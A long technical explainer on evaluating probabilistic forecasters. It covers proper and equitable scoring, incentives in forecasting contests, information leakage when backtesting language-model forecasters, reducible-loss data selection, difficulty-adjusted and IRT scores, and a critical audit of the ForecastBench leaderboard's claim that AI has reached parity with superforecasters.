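The proof covers yes/no events and additive scores, meaning averages in which each forecast's score depends only on that forecast and its outcome. Skill scores that take their reference from the sample are not additive. Jolliffe and Stephenson suspect that the conflict extends to them, but did not prove it. The result also requires strictly proper scores. Zero–one loss is proper but not strictly proper, and it is equitable at a base rate of 0.5 because every constant forecast has an expected loss of 0.5. Absolute error is also equitable at that base rate, but it isn't proper.

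Whether a forecaster has skill can depend on which uninformed forecast serves as the reference. At a base rate of 0.5, someone who picks probabilities at random between 0 and 1 has an expected Brier score of 0.333. A forecaster who scores 0.28 has a skill score of 0.16 against the random guesser and −0.12 against a forecast of the base rate.

Jolliffe and Stephenson consider propriety more important than equitability and would give up the latter. They suggest that a forecaster should claim skill only after beating the best score an uninformed forecast could get. For the Brier score and log loss, that is the score of the best constant forecast. Using the sample's own base rate as the constant sets a demanding standard, since nobody knows it beforehand. They also suggest dropping the word "skill", publishing the scores and comparing forecasters in pairs. Two models that answered the same questions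 can be compared this way without losing anything.

### Scoring only the events that happened

After a disaster, people ask who predicted it. If forecasters are judged only then, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma and introduce it with the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court later convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter over the lack of a warning. The scientists were acquitted in 2015.

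In the simulation, a quantity is the sum of a signal and random noise that has twice the signal's variance. The perfect forecaster knows the signal and gives the correct distribution around it. The uninformed forecaster knows only the long-run distribution. The extremist also knows the signal, but always forecasts values 2.5 standard deviations too high. The table gives their average log scores over 10,000 cases, where lower is better. The censored score in the last column is explained below.

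| Forecaster | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes only | Censored log score on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.164 |
| Uninformed | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.205 |

The extremist does best on the extreme outcomes but by far the worst overall. In the running example, someone who said 0.99 on every question would average 0.0001 on the 50 events that happened, compared with A's 0.090, but 0.490 on all 100 questions.

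Sorting by outcome also makes honest forecasters look biased. A is perfectly calibrated, but A's average forecast was 0.82 on the events that happened, which looks too low, and 0.18 on those that didn't, which looks too high. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same error in retail, where managers ask whether the forecast was good only after the strawberries have sold out by midday. The forecasts will then seem too low, even if they were right on average.

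Grouping events by the forecast is safe, because a calibrated forecaster's events should happen at the stated rate in every group. People who care mainly about extremes can also use a score designed for them. The censored log score in the table is the usual log loss when the outcome is extreme. Otherwise, it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to staying below the extreme range. It is proper, and it again ranks the perfect forecaster first. But Lerch and colleagues found that tests with weighted scores were generally no better than tests with ordinary ones at telling a good forecaster from a bad one. The ordinary log score often did as well or better, even when only the extremes were of interest.

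The questions that get scored can be a skewed selection by accident. Metaculus gives the example of a ten-year tournament with 100 questions, each asking whether something will happen before the deadline. Each event has a 20% chance of happening. After a year, about two events will have happened, and no question can have resolved no. On those two questions, a forecaster who always said 0.2 has a Brier score of 0.64 (lower is better), and one who always said 0.5 has 0.25. After ten years, the first forecaster's score is 0.16 and the second's is still 0.25. Metaculus therefore leaves a question out of the comparison until its scheduled date, even if the answer is already known.

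### Prizes for coming first

A proper score encourages honesty if forecasters want the best possible score, but a prize for first place can give them a reason to misreport. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters competing on a single event. The first believes it has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they believe has a 20% chance. If the first instead reports more than 90%, they win whenever the event happens, which they believe has an 80% chance.

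Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled competitors who care about both their score and their rank, and found that they should typically exaggerate their forecasts towards 0 or 1. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to forecast college basketball games, has described modelling both the games and the likely entries of rivals, then looking for the submission with the best chance of a prize.

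The best forecaster in a competition may gain by giving more moderate probabilities than they believe, rather than exaggerated ones. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that this is true however many events there are, which disproves the common belief that a large number of events makes contestants honest. MacKay hedged in this way when leading a university football forecasting tournament with a few games left, by submitting more cautious forecasts than the calculations supported. Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants are roughly honest if they are uncertain enough about the events and about which of them is better.

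MacKay recommends collecting all forecasts before the first result. This stops forecasters from adjusting later forecasts according to whether they are ahead or behind, but it doesn't prevent the gamble in the 0.8 and 0.9 example, where both forecasters report in advance. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honest reporting strictly best. Such a rule has only finitely many ways to choose winners, while forecasters have infinitely many possible reports, so a forecaster can sometimes change a report without affecting who wins.

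They fix this with a lottery. With *n* forecasters, each starts with a 1/*n* chance of winning. The organiser then raises or lowers that chance by 1/*n* times the difference between the forecaster's score and the average of the others' scores. The score is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. In the example, the honest forecaster, who reports 0.8, wins with probability 0.485 if the event happens and 0.585 if it doesn't. Given their belief, their overall chance of winning is 0.505, and reporting 0.95 instead would lower it to 0.494.

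With several events, the organiser can hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most. If the events are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of events grows. Honesty remains the best strategy as long as forecasters can't learn anything about one event from news about another.

The lottery is less accurate than a direct comparison of scores. Against D, A would win each draw with an average probability of 0.52, so A would win the prize only about 66% of the time with 100 questions and 90% with 1,000. Comparing total Brier scores would pick A more than 99% of the time on 100 questions if both were honest. The lottery also needs a bounded score, so log loss is unsuitable. It makes sense for a contest whose entrants will respond to the prize. For fixed models whose forecasts don't depend on the contest, the ordinary paired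 comparison is better.

A leaderboard can reward gambling even if nobody intends to gamble. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) illustrates this with a series of coin flips. A hidden event sets the probability of heads to either 2/3 or 1/3 for the whole series, and both cases are equally likely. An honest forecaster always says 1/2 and has a log loss of 0.69. One gambler always says 2/3 and another always says 1/3. The gambler who guesses the hidden event correctly has an expected loss of 0.64, and the other has an expected loss of 0.87. Over a long series, one of the gamblers will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster, though each gambler does worse than the honest forecaster when averaged over the two cases.

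The result of one election can affect the answers to hundreds of questions about the following year. If a developer tests many models on those questions and keeps the best one, it may be the one whose bias happened to match the result. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models consistently bet on one outcome across related questions. They recommend testing over several separate periods with different forecast dates, so that no single event affects them all.

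### Testing on events that have already happened

Developers often test language models on past questions because waiting for new events can take months. Such a test measures forecasting skill only if the model has no access to later information, and Paleka and colleagues describe several ways this condition fails.

The choice of questions can give away their answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a developer uses the question in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the developer can only know the answer already if it is no. Paleka and colleagues found that inclusion revealed the outcome in a similar way for at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and 10% in another. Developers can avoid this by using only questions whose answers would be known by now, whatever they turned out to be.

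Questions written after the fact from news reports raise another problem, because news mostly covers things that happened. One set asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Few people would have thought to ask this in advance, so the fact that it was asked suggests the answer is yes. After training on earlier questions from the same set, a small language model from 2021 answered over 80% of the set's yes/no questions correctly without any news.

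Search engines are probably the largest source of leaks. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for pages on 393 past Metaculus questions, limiting the results to pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41% a page directly gave the answer. On DuckDuckGo the figures were 81% and 55%. One page, a missile database first published in 2017, listed launches up to 2023. Another was an old article with a sidebar linking to recent news.

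El Lahib and colleagues then gave a language model different sets of these pages for 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with pages that strongly leaked the answers. They chose questions for which some page revealed the answer, so the average effect on a normal test would be smaller. But if only two in five questions had such leaks and the rest gained nothing, the average score would still improve by about 0.05, several times the usual gap between good models.

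Filtering the pages reduces the problem. *OracleProto* (2026) removes search results that contain later information and then checks a random sample of 10,000 that remain. An AI reviewer flagged 137 (1.37%) as leaks. Human reviewers agreed with all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the others. Even at that rate, a model that reads 20 results for a question has a 24% chance of seeing at least one later fact if leaks are independent, though that fact may not help with the question. Saved copies of web pages from the time are safer, but a modern search engine may still rank them by what later became important. Paleka and colleagues found that a search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute.

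The model's own knowledge may also extend past the cutoff date its developer states. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the date of a November 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping when told that its knowledge ran to November. Paleka and colleagues note that it might have guessed, since reports of a possible meeting had appeared in October. They treat a model's release date as the only firm limit, provided nobody has updated its instructions since.

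Errors in the recorded answers can distort the results even without a leak. Paleka and colleagues calculate that if the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and 2% of the answers are wrong, an honest forecaster can lower the expected log loss by never forecasting below about 0.04 or above 0.96. The gain is small, about 0.001, but it means that honest forecasts near 0 and 1 no longer minimise the expected log loss.

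The cleanest test is to ask models about events that haven't happened yet, as the public leaderboard ForecastBench does, but a model can still score well there by copying a market price.

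## Using the score as a measure of difficulty

A high loss can have several causes, which is a problem when it is used to measure difficulty. A test on future events needs new questions in every round, so two models released a year apart will have answered different ones. Comparing their average scores requires knowing which model had the harder questions, and people may try to infer this from the scores because hard questions usually produce high losses. Developers face the same problem when they treat a high loss on a training example as a sign that the model still has something to learn from it.

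### Three questions with the same loss

Under any proper score, the expected loss on a single question is

irreducible loss + distance of the forecast from the best one available.

This is the split into entropy and divergence again, with the best available forecast in place of the forecaster's own belief. The irreducible loss depends on the question and on what anyone could find out about it, while the distance depends on the forecaster. Suppose a model says 0.5 on three yes/no questions:

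| Question | Irreducible loss (nats) | Distance from the best forecast | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a fair coin land heads? | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Is this statement, which the model never learned, true? | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Will an event with a 90% chance happen? | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.693 |

More training can't improve the forecast for the coin, but it could remove all of the loss on the factual question and about half of the loss on the event. The self-expected score is also 0.693 in all three cases, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

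How much of the loss is irreducible depends on the information the model can use. The factual question has no irreducible loss for a model that can search a library, but it may have a lot for one that must answer from memory. Irreducible loss also depends on when the forecast is made. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, present Prophet Arena, which tests language models on live prediction-market questions. They point out that the same event may be very uncertain a week ahead and almost settled a few hours before the result, so raw Brier scores from different lead times mix skill with difficulty.

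The score on one question also includes luck, which averages out over many questions of the same kind. But the mix of questions can change an average as much as switching to a better model. About three quarters of Prophet Arena's events were about sport. Yang and colleagues compared the full set with a smaller one that had equal shares of sport, entertainment, politics and other topics. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.179 on the full set to 0.128 on the balanced one. That difference of 0.051 equals the gap on the full set between GPT-5 and Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of the five models. The change in mix did not alter the order of the five models, as long as they all answered the same questions.

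### Subtracting the part that cannot be learned

One solution is to estimate the irreducible loss separately and subtract it. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to choose training examples. Earlier methods often chose the examples with the highest loss, to avoid wasting time on those the model already predicted well. But large collections from the web contain many wrong labels, and a wrongly labelled picture keeps a high loss as long as the model has not memorised the error.

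Mindermann and colleagues started from a different aim, which was to find the example that would most improve the model's predictions on a separate holdout set. Training on each candidate in turn to find out would take far too long. Bayes' rule offers a shortcut, because the influence is the same in both directions. The amount by which learning from one example improves the log probability of the holdout data equals the amount by which learning from the holdout data improves the log probability of that example. The gain from an example is therefore

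current model's loss on it − loss on it after also learning from the holdout data.

The second loss is still expensive to compute, so they replaced it with the loss of a small model trained once on the holdout data alone. They call this the irreducible holdout loss, and the difference is the reducible holdout loss. At each step, the method draws a large random batch, computes the difference for every example in it, and trains on the top tenth. Three invented pictures show how the choice works:

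| Picture | Current model's probability for the label | Holdout model's probability | Current loss | Holdout loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.020 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Wrongly labelled | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.605 | 4.605 | 0 |
| Learnable but not yet learned | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.609 | 0.223 | 1.386 |

Choosing the picture with the highest loss would mean training on the wrong label. Subtracting the holdout model's loss first leads to the third picture instead. The first row's value is negative because the holdout model is worse than the current one, so its loss is only a rough stand-in for the true irreducible loss.

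The shortcuts do change which examples the method chooses. On a small task with handwritten digits, Mindermann and colleagues compared each simplified version with a very expensive one that followed the formula closely. The rank correlation between the two orderings fell from 0.75 with the mildest simplification to 0.51 with all of them in place. (Part of the fall arises because models trained on different examples drift apart.) The method still worked well on image recognition, as the final accuracies show:

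| Data | Random choice | Highest loss | Lowest holdout loss | Highest reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 90% | 60% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 with 10% of labels randomised | 85% | 28% | 62% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54% | 42% | 43% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100 with 10% of labels randomised | 50% | 4% | 43% | 60% |
| Clothing-1M | 70% | 65% | 48% | 72% |

Choosing the examples with the highest loss was slightly better than random choice on clean CIFAR-10 but did very badly once a tenth of the labels were random. Choosing those with the lowest holdout loss avoids bad labels but keeps picking easy pictures, and it did badly everywhere, so both parts of the subtraction matter. On Clothing-1M, a set of over a million clothing pictures from the web, many with wrong labels, the method passed 69% accuracy after 2 passes through the data, while random choice took 30. It did so even though the holdout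 model was only 62% accurate itself. The numbers of passes leave out the work of scoring ten times as many examples as the model trains on.

Later work on text was less encouraging. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, an early language model, from scratch for a fixed amount of computing time that included each method's overhead. After 24 hours on web text, the loss on new text was worse with reducible-loss selection (2.16) than with random choice (2.10). Overhead explains only part of this. In a 12-hour run that did not count the time spent on selection, the method had a slightly better loss than random choice (2.19 against 2.21) but a slightly worse average score on a set of language-understanding tests (77.2 against 77.8). The method's clear successes are therefore on labelled pictures, especially where many labels are wrong.

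*Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) applies the idea to reinforcement learning and describes the difference in losses as a measure of information gain. The noisy-television problem shows why this measure is attractive. In the two-coin example, a second model trained on earlier tosses would do no better than the agent on the fair coin, but its average loss on the biased coin would be 0.368 nats lower, so only the biased coin would have a reducible loss.

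The subtraction can mislead, however, when a fact appears only once in all the data, such as a stranger's telephone number. The fact is as unpredictable to the holdout model as a coin toss, so its reducible loss is near zero even though a model could learn it perfectly. This does little harm if the aim is to predict new data, but it makes the holdout loss a poor measure of how knowable such facts are.

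### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Forecasters can't usually train a holdout model on future events, but another forecaster can serve a similar purpose. Suppose forecaster F answers a set of questions on which the event always has a 60% chance, and says 0.6 every time. F's expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is the best anyone can do on those questions. Forecaster D answers the 100 questions of the running example, which are easier, and scores 0.13 despite being underconfident. D's raw score is much better than F's, even though F's forecasts are perfect.

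Suppose forecaster G answered both sets, giving 0.5 on F's questions and 0.8 or 0.2 on D's. G scores 0.25 on F's questions and 0.10 on D's. Subtracting G's score on each set from the original forecaster's score gives −0.01 for F and +0.03 for D, which puts them in the right order.

The subtraction works exactly here because G is equally far from the best possible forecast on both sets, with a loss 0.01 above the irreducible losses of 0.24 and 0.09. If G had forecast 0.5 on every question, it would have scored 0.25 on both sets. The subtraction would then have given −0.01 for F and −0.12 for D, so D would again have looked much better. A reference forecaster measures difficulty well only if its skill doesn't vary between the sets.

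Prediction-market prices are a common reference because every question on the market has one. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* recommends them as a rough measure of how predictable an event is at each moment. But it also found that the market did worse than several leading models long before the result and better than them shortly before it. The gap between the market and the best forecast therefore probably changes with time, and beating the market a month ahead may take less skill than beating it on the last day. Yang and colleagues left out forecasts made within three hours of the result, reasoning that these mostly test access to the latest news.

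*Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses the market in the same way. The agent and the market answer the same questions, so subtracting one Brier score from the other cancels the uncertainty terms. If the market is well calibrated, the agent's advantage is its resolution minus both the market's resolution and its own calibration error. The benchmark's designers expect this advantage to be only about 0.01 to 0.03 on busy markets, which is too small to establish with 100 questions.

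### A forecaster effect plus a question effect

Real tests have many forecasters, each of whom answers some of the questions. The standard way to use all their answers is a two-way model:

score = forecaster effect + question effect + luck.

A forecaster's effect is how much higher or lower their scores tend to be than other people's, and a question's effect is how much it raises or lowers everyone's scores. To fit the model, we start with a guess for every forecaster effect. We estimate each question's effect as the average of the scores on it after subtracting the effects of the people who answered. We then estimate each forecaster's effect as the average of their scores after subtracting the question effects, and repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing. With F, D and G, this gives the same answers as simple subtraction. If G's effect is set to zero, the question effects are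 0.25 and 0.10, F's effect is −0.01 and D's is +0.03.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses this approach in its ForecastBench benchmark. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, call the result a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. They estimate question effects with a two-way model for questions generated from public statistics, and use the market's Brier score instead for questions from prediction markets.

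The model can compare two forecasters only if a chain of shared questions connects them. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shared no questions with the superforecasters, who were chosen for their strong records and had made their forecasts in July 2024. The comparison relied on other models that shared questions with each of them, and every link in such a chain adds error. If two forecasters share 500 questions and the per-question difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of their average difference is about 0.007. Over a chain of three such links it is about 0.012, which is large compared with the gaps between good forecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* calls such a comparison "extrapolated, not head-to-head". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has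 an interest in the result, but the criticism is right.

A more basic assumption is that a hard question raises everyone's expected score by the same amount. This fails for forecasters A and B. On fair coins, both say 0.5 and score 0.25. On the 100 questions in the running example, A scores 0.09 and B still scores 0.25. Moving from those questions to the coins raises A's score by 0.16 and leaves B's unchanged. If A answered mostly coins and B mostly easier questions, the estimated gap between them would depend on who else took part.

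*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested the assumption on 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts on market questions. If it held exactly, a rise of 0.1 in the market's Brier score on a question would come with a rise of 0.1 in the average forecaster's score. The actual rise was about 0.067. Suppose one forecaster's questions have an average market score 0.05 higher than another's. By this estimate, the first forecaster's score would be about 0.034 worse, but the adjustment would subtract the full 0.05, giving that forecaster an undeserved advantage of 0.016.

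Some of that shortfall comes from luck and caution rather than difficulty. On the likely half of the running example, the unlikely outcome raises A's Brier score from 0.01 to 0.81 and the more cautious D's from 0.09 to 0.49, so D's score moves half as much as A's on equally hard questions. Dominus's other test avoids this by sorting questions by market price, which doesn't depend on the outcome. Compared with the market, the average forecaster did best where the price was near 0.5 and worst where it was near 0 or 1, with a difference of 0.035. Among forecasters who matched or beat the market, the difference was only 0.013. The assumption is therefore wrong on average, but it distorts comparisons between strong forecasters less.

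### Peer scores, skill scores and a simulation

A peer score compares a forecaster with the other people who answered the same question. On Metaculus, it is the average log loss of the others minus the forecaster's own, multiplied by 100, so higher is better and zero is average. This removes the question's difficulty without a model, but the score then depends on who else answered. In the running example, D's peer score is −11.6 if the only other forecaster is A, and +25.2 if the only other forecaster is B. The two-way model corrects for this by estimating forecasters' skill and questions' difficulty together.

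Some tournaments use a z-score, which is a forecaster's score minus the average score on the question, divided by the spread of the scores. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) describes it as one of the simpler common adjustments. As with GRPO, dividing by the spread can reward misreporting.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared several methods by simulation, where the forecasters' true order of skill is known. According to Dominus, the rank correlations between each method's ranking and the true one were as follows:

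| Method | Rank correlation with the true order |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score, absolute version | 0.78 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 |

Every adjustment improved considerably on the raw Brier score. The difficulty-adjusted score is the institute's own method, and any simulation favours methods with assumptions similar to those built into it. However, some scenarios used questions on which the market and the forecasters disagreed more than usual about difficulty, so the simulation did not simply equate difficulty for the market with difficulty for everyone. The ranking of methods is probably more reliable than the exact correlations, which depend on how much the simulated question sets overlapped.

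### Questions that separate forecasters

A two-way model gives every question equal influence on a forecaster's estimated skill, including fair coins, which don't distinguish A from B at all. Item response models, which come from educational testing, also estimate how well each question separates strong forecasters from weak ones. In the basic version, the chance that a person answers a test question correctly is

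1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the person's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. If *a* is 3, someone whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 95% chance of a right answer, and someone one unit below has a 5% chance. If *a* is 0.3, the chances are 57% and 43%, so the answer says little about who is better.

Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, adapted this to the Brier score. They rounded each forecast to one of six values from 0 to 1, which leaves six possible scores. In their model, the chance that a forecaster gets a score *s* is proportional to

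e^(*a*(1 − *s*)(*θ* − *b* − *r*)),

where *r* is a constant for each possible score that stays the same on every question. As ability rises, better scores become more likely, and this happens faster when *a* is large. The estimate of a forecaster's ability then depends on a weighted sum of their Brier scores, with each question's discrimination as its weight. A question on which skill makes no difference counts for almost nothing.

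Bo and colleagues used forecasts of world events from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers chose which questions to answer. People tend to choose questions they find easy or know well, which makes their average Brier scores look better. The full data set had about 458,000 forecasts from over 4,300 people, but roughly two thirds of the possible answers were missing. Bo and colleagues began with 241 people who had answered most of 157 yes/no questions. Ability estimated from the first three years predicted forecasters' fourth-year Brier scores better than their earlier Brier scores did. This is good evidence for the method because it tests the estimates against later performance instead of simulated true values.

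The method assumes that forecasting is one ability, so someone who is excellent on elections and poor on epidemics gets a single number somewhere in between. Bo and colleagues suggest that it could compare financial analysts who cover the car industry with others who cover telecommunications. Because the two groups share no questions, the comparison assumes that both come from one population with the same range of ability. If the telecommunications analysts were better forecasters, the model would rate their questions as easier instead of rating the analysts as more able.

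In its published results, Prophet Arena ranks models by average Brier score, alongside calibration error and the returns from betting on their forecasts. Its ranking software can also fit an item response model, according to AI Prophet's *PM-RANK Documentation*. The software's package page, *pm rank*, describes a script that computes correlations between the rankings from the item response model, the Brier score, market earnings and other methods. This check is useful for any leaderboard because the choice of adjustment matters only where the rankings differ.

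*Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* goes further in separating the kinds of difficulty. Its model, fitted to 1,194 forecasters who gave ranges of values for uncertain quantities, has separate numbers for each question's irreducible uncertainty, difficulty and discrimination. It represents irreducible uncertainty as a bias that all forecasters share. But each question has only one outcome, so a shared bias could mean either that something improbable happened or that everyone overlooked the same evidence. Telling these apart requires information from outside the scores, such as knowing that a forecaster who did well on the question had better evidence.

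An adjustment that works for measurement may be unsafe as a reward. Subtracting a question effect is safe because a forecaster who doesn't trade on a market can't influence the market's score, and one forecaster has almost no influence on an estimate based on hundreds of other people. Weighting questions by discrimination is unsafe because the model estimates the weights after the outcomes are known.

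## Checking a public leaderboard: ForecastBench

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's public leaderboard, ranks AI systems and people by how well they forecast real events. The institute updates the scores every night as questions resolve. The headline number is a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty and converted to a scale from 0 to 100. In July 2026 the institute announced, based on the leaderboard, that AI systems had probably caught up with the best human forecasters. This claim about skill depends on the questions, the scale and the market price that entrants see before they answer.

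### Questions, boards and a human baseline

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) uses only questions about the future. A new round opens every two weeks and, according to Bastani and colleagues, now has 500 yes/no questions split into two halves.

The market half has 250 questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Entrants give one forecast for each. The dataset half has questions made from templates and public statistics on armed conflict, the economy, share prices and Wikipedia entries. One was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. Entrants give up to eight forecasts for each of these questions, for dates from a week to ten years ahead.

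Market questions and dataset questions each make up half of the overall score. The superforecasters have 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset questions, so one market question counts about nine times as much as one dataset question.

The institute keeps three boards. Entrants on the tournament board may use any method, including searching the web and combining models, and they see the market price in the question. The baseline board, which the institute plans to retire, tests plain models without showing them the price. The preliminary board ranks newcomers on dataset questions alone during the 50 days they must wait to join the tournament board.

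The human baseline dates from July 2024, when Karger's team gave 200 of the questions to superforecasters and to members of the public and scored each group's median forecast. Good Judgment estimates that about eight of the 39 superforecasters answered each question. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, against 0.121 for the public's and 0.122 for the best model, which had seen the crowd's forecast on market questions. The superforecasters' lead over that model was statistically significant (*p* < 0.001).

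| Date | Measure | Superforecasters | Best AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 round | Brier score, all questions | 0.096 | 0.122 |
| October 2025 | Difficulty-adjusted Brier score, all questions | 0.081 | 0.101 |
| March 2026 | Brier Index, all questions | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| April 2026 | Brier Index, market questions | 80.3 | 75.8 |
| August 2026 | Brier Index, market questions | 75.6 | 76.6 |

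Lower is better in the first two rows and higher is better in the rest. The superforecasters' number is different in every row, although they forecast only once.

The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. On 19 November, after talking to people at the institute, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans, and still linked to the July announcement as evidence. The human baseline therefore still seems to have been the 2024 forecasts.

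### The Brier Index

The Brier Index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster gets 100, someone who always says 0.5 gets 50, and someone who is always certain and always wrong gets 0. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced it in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because few people can tell whether a Brier score of 0.086 is good. An index of 70.6 is what someone would get by giving 70.6% to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that didn't. The index is not a percentage of correct answers.

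The post originally described the index as strictly proper because it always moves in the opposite direction to the Brier score. Readers objected, and the institute published a correction on 5 March 2026. On a single question, the index is 100 × (1 − |*p* − *y*|). This is absolute error on a reversed scale, so it has the same defect. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 has an expected index of 58 if they report 0.7 and 70 if they report 1.

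The distortion shrinks quickly as questions are added, because the average Brier score varies less, so taking its square root has less effect on the best report. With ten independent questions that each have a 70% chance of resolving yes, the best report is about 0.72, and with several hundred it is almost exactly 0.7.

None of this affects the ranking, because the institute takes the root only after averaging. Taking it question by question would change the order in the running example:

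| Forecaster | Average Brier score | Index of the average | Average of the per-question indexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.090 | 70.0 | 82.0 |
| B | 0.250 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| C | 0.098 | 68.7 | 89.2 |
| D | 0.130 | 63.9 | 66.0 |

C would overtake A, as it does on absolute error.

The new scale did change the date on which the institute expected AI to match superforecasters. The institute estimates this date by drawing a straight line through the best models' scores over time. As of March 2026, the line through the Brier scores would reach the superforecasters' score in March 2027, and the line through the indexes would reach it in May 2027. A fall in the Brier score from 0.12 to 0.10 adds 3.0 points to the index, and a fall from 0.10 to 0.08 adds 3.3. Steady progress on the Brier score is therefore accelerating progress on the index, and a straight line doesn't capture that acceleration. Kučinskas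 and colleagues say they have no strong evidence that progress is closer to linear on one scale than on the other.

A two-month difference is small compared with the uncertainty, since the interval for the later date ran from April 2026 to May 2028. The estimate had also moved for other reasons. In October 2025 the projected date was November 2026.

### The index that fell while the forecasts stayed the same

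Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions dropped from 80.3 to 75.6. Dominus found the cause in the benchmark's public code.

For each market question, the institute computes the market's Brier score from the price on the day forecasts were due and subtracts it from the forecaster's score. The average of these differences is the adjusted score, which is negative for anyone who beats the market. The institute then adds back a constant, the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions, and converts the sum to an index. The constant changes whenever more questions resolve.

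| | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market's average Brier score (the constant) | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index for submitting the due-date price | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The market did worse on the questions that resolved during those four months, so the constant rose by 37% and every index fell. Comparing the superforecasters' August index of 75.6 with the best AI system's April index of 75.8 would wrongly suggest that the AI had caught up in April.

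Good Judgment made a related mistake that month. It converted the two April indexes back into Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059 and concluded that the AI's error rate was about 50% larger. But nobody received those scores, because both include the constant. With August's constant, the same adjusted scores would become 0.060 and 0.079, and the AI's error rate would look 33% larger. Only the difference between the scores, 0.020, is the same in both months. The adjusted score is the one to use for comparisons over time.

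### The claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* appeared on 16 July 2026. The top system came from Cassi AI, whose software writes sub-questions, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. One-sided tests of whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters gave *p*-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

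According to the same post, the human forecasts are from 2024, and the statistical bridge to the present becomes less reliable with time. The intervals overlap a great deal, so the institute considers the results "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance". Alexander's "equal or beat" is a stronger claim.

A *p*-value of 0.41 means that chance alone would often produce a gap this large between equally good forecasters. It does not mean that they are equally good, because a test with few questions can miss a real difference. In Dominus's figures for market questions, Cassi's adjusted score is −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055) and the superforecasters' is −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016). The difference of 0.005 has a standard error of about 0.012. If one side were better by 0.017, the superforecasters' margin over the market, a comparison this noisy would detect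 the difference only about a quarter of the time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published on 24 July, objected that the institute was comparing machines that keep improving with people measured at a single point in time. Good Judgment sells forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but readers can check most of its objections for themselves.

Its best argument is that the superforecasters answered many questions in little time, mostly alone and with little updating, whereas research on forecasting tournaments found that teams do better than individuals. The baseline is therefore the median of hurried individual forecasts, and matching it is easier than matching superforecasters at their best. A commenter on Bastani and colleagues' October 2025 post made the opposite complaint, that the board compares one model with the median of a crowd, which usually beats the crowd's individual members.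 Both objections are correct, but the second applies less to Cassi, which combines several models.

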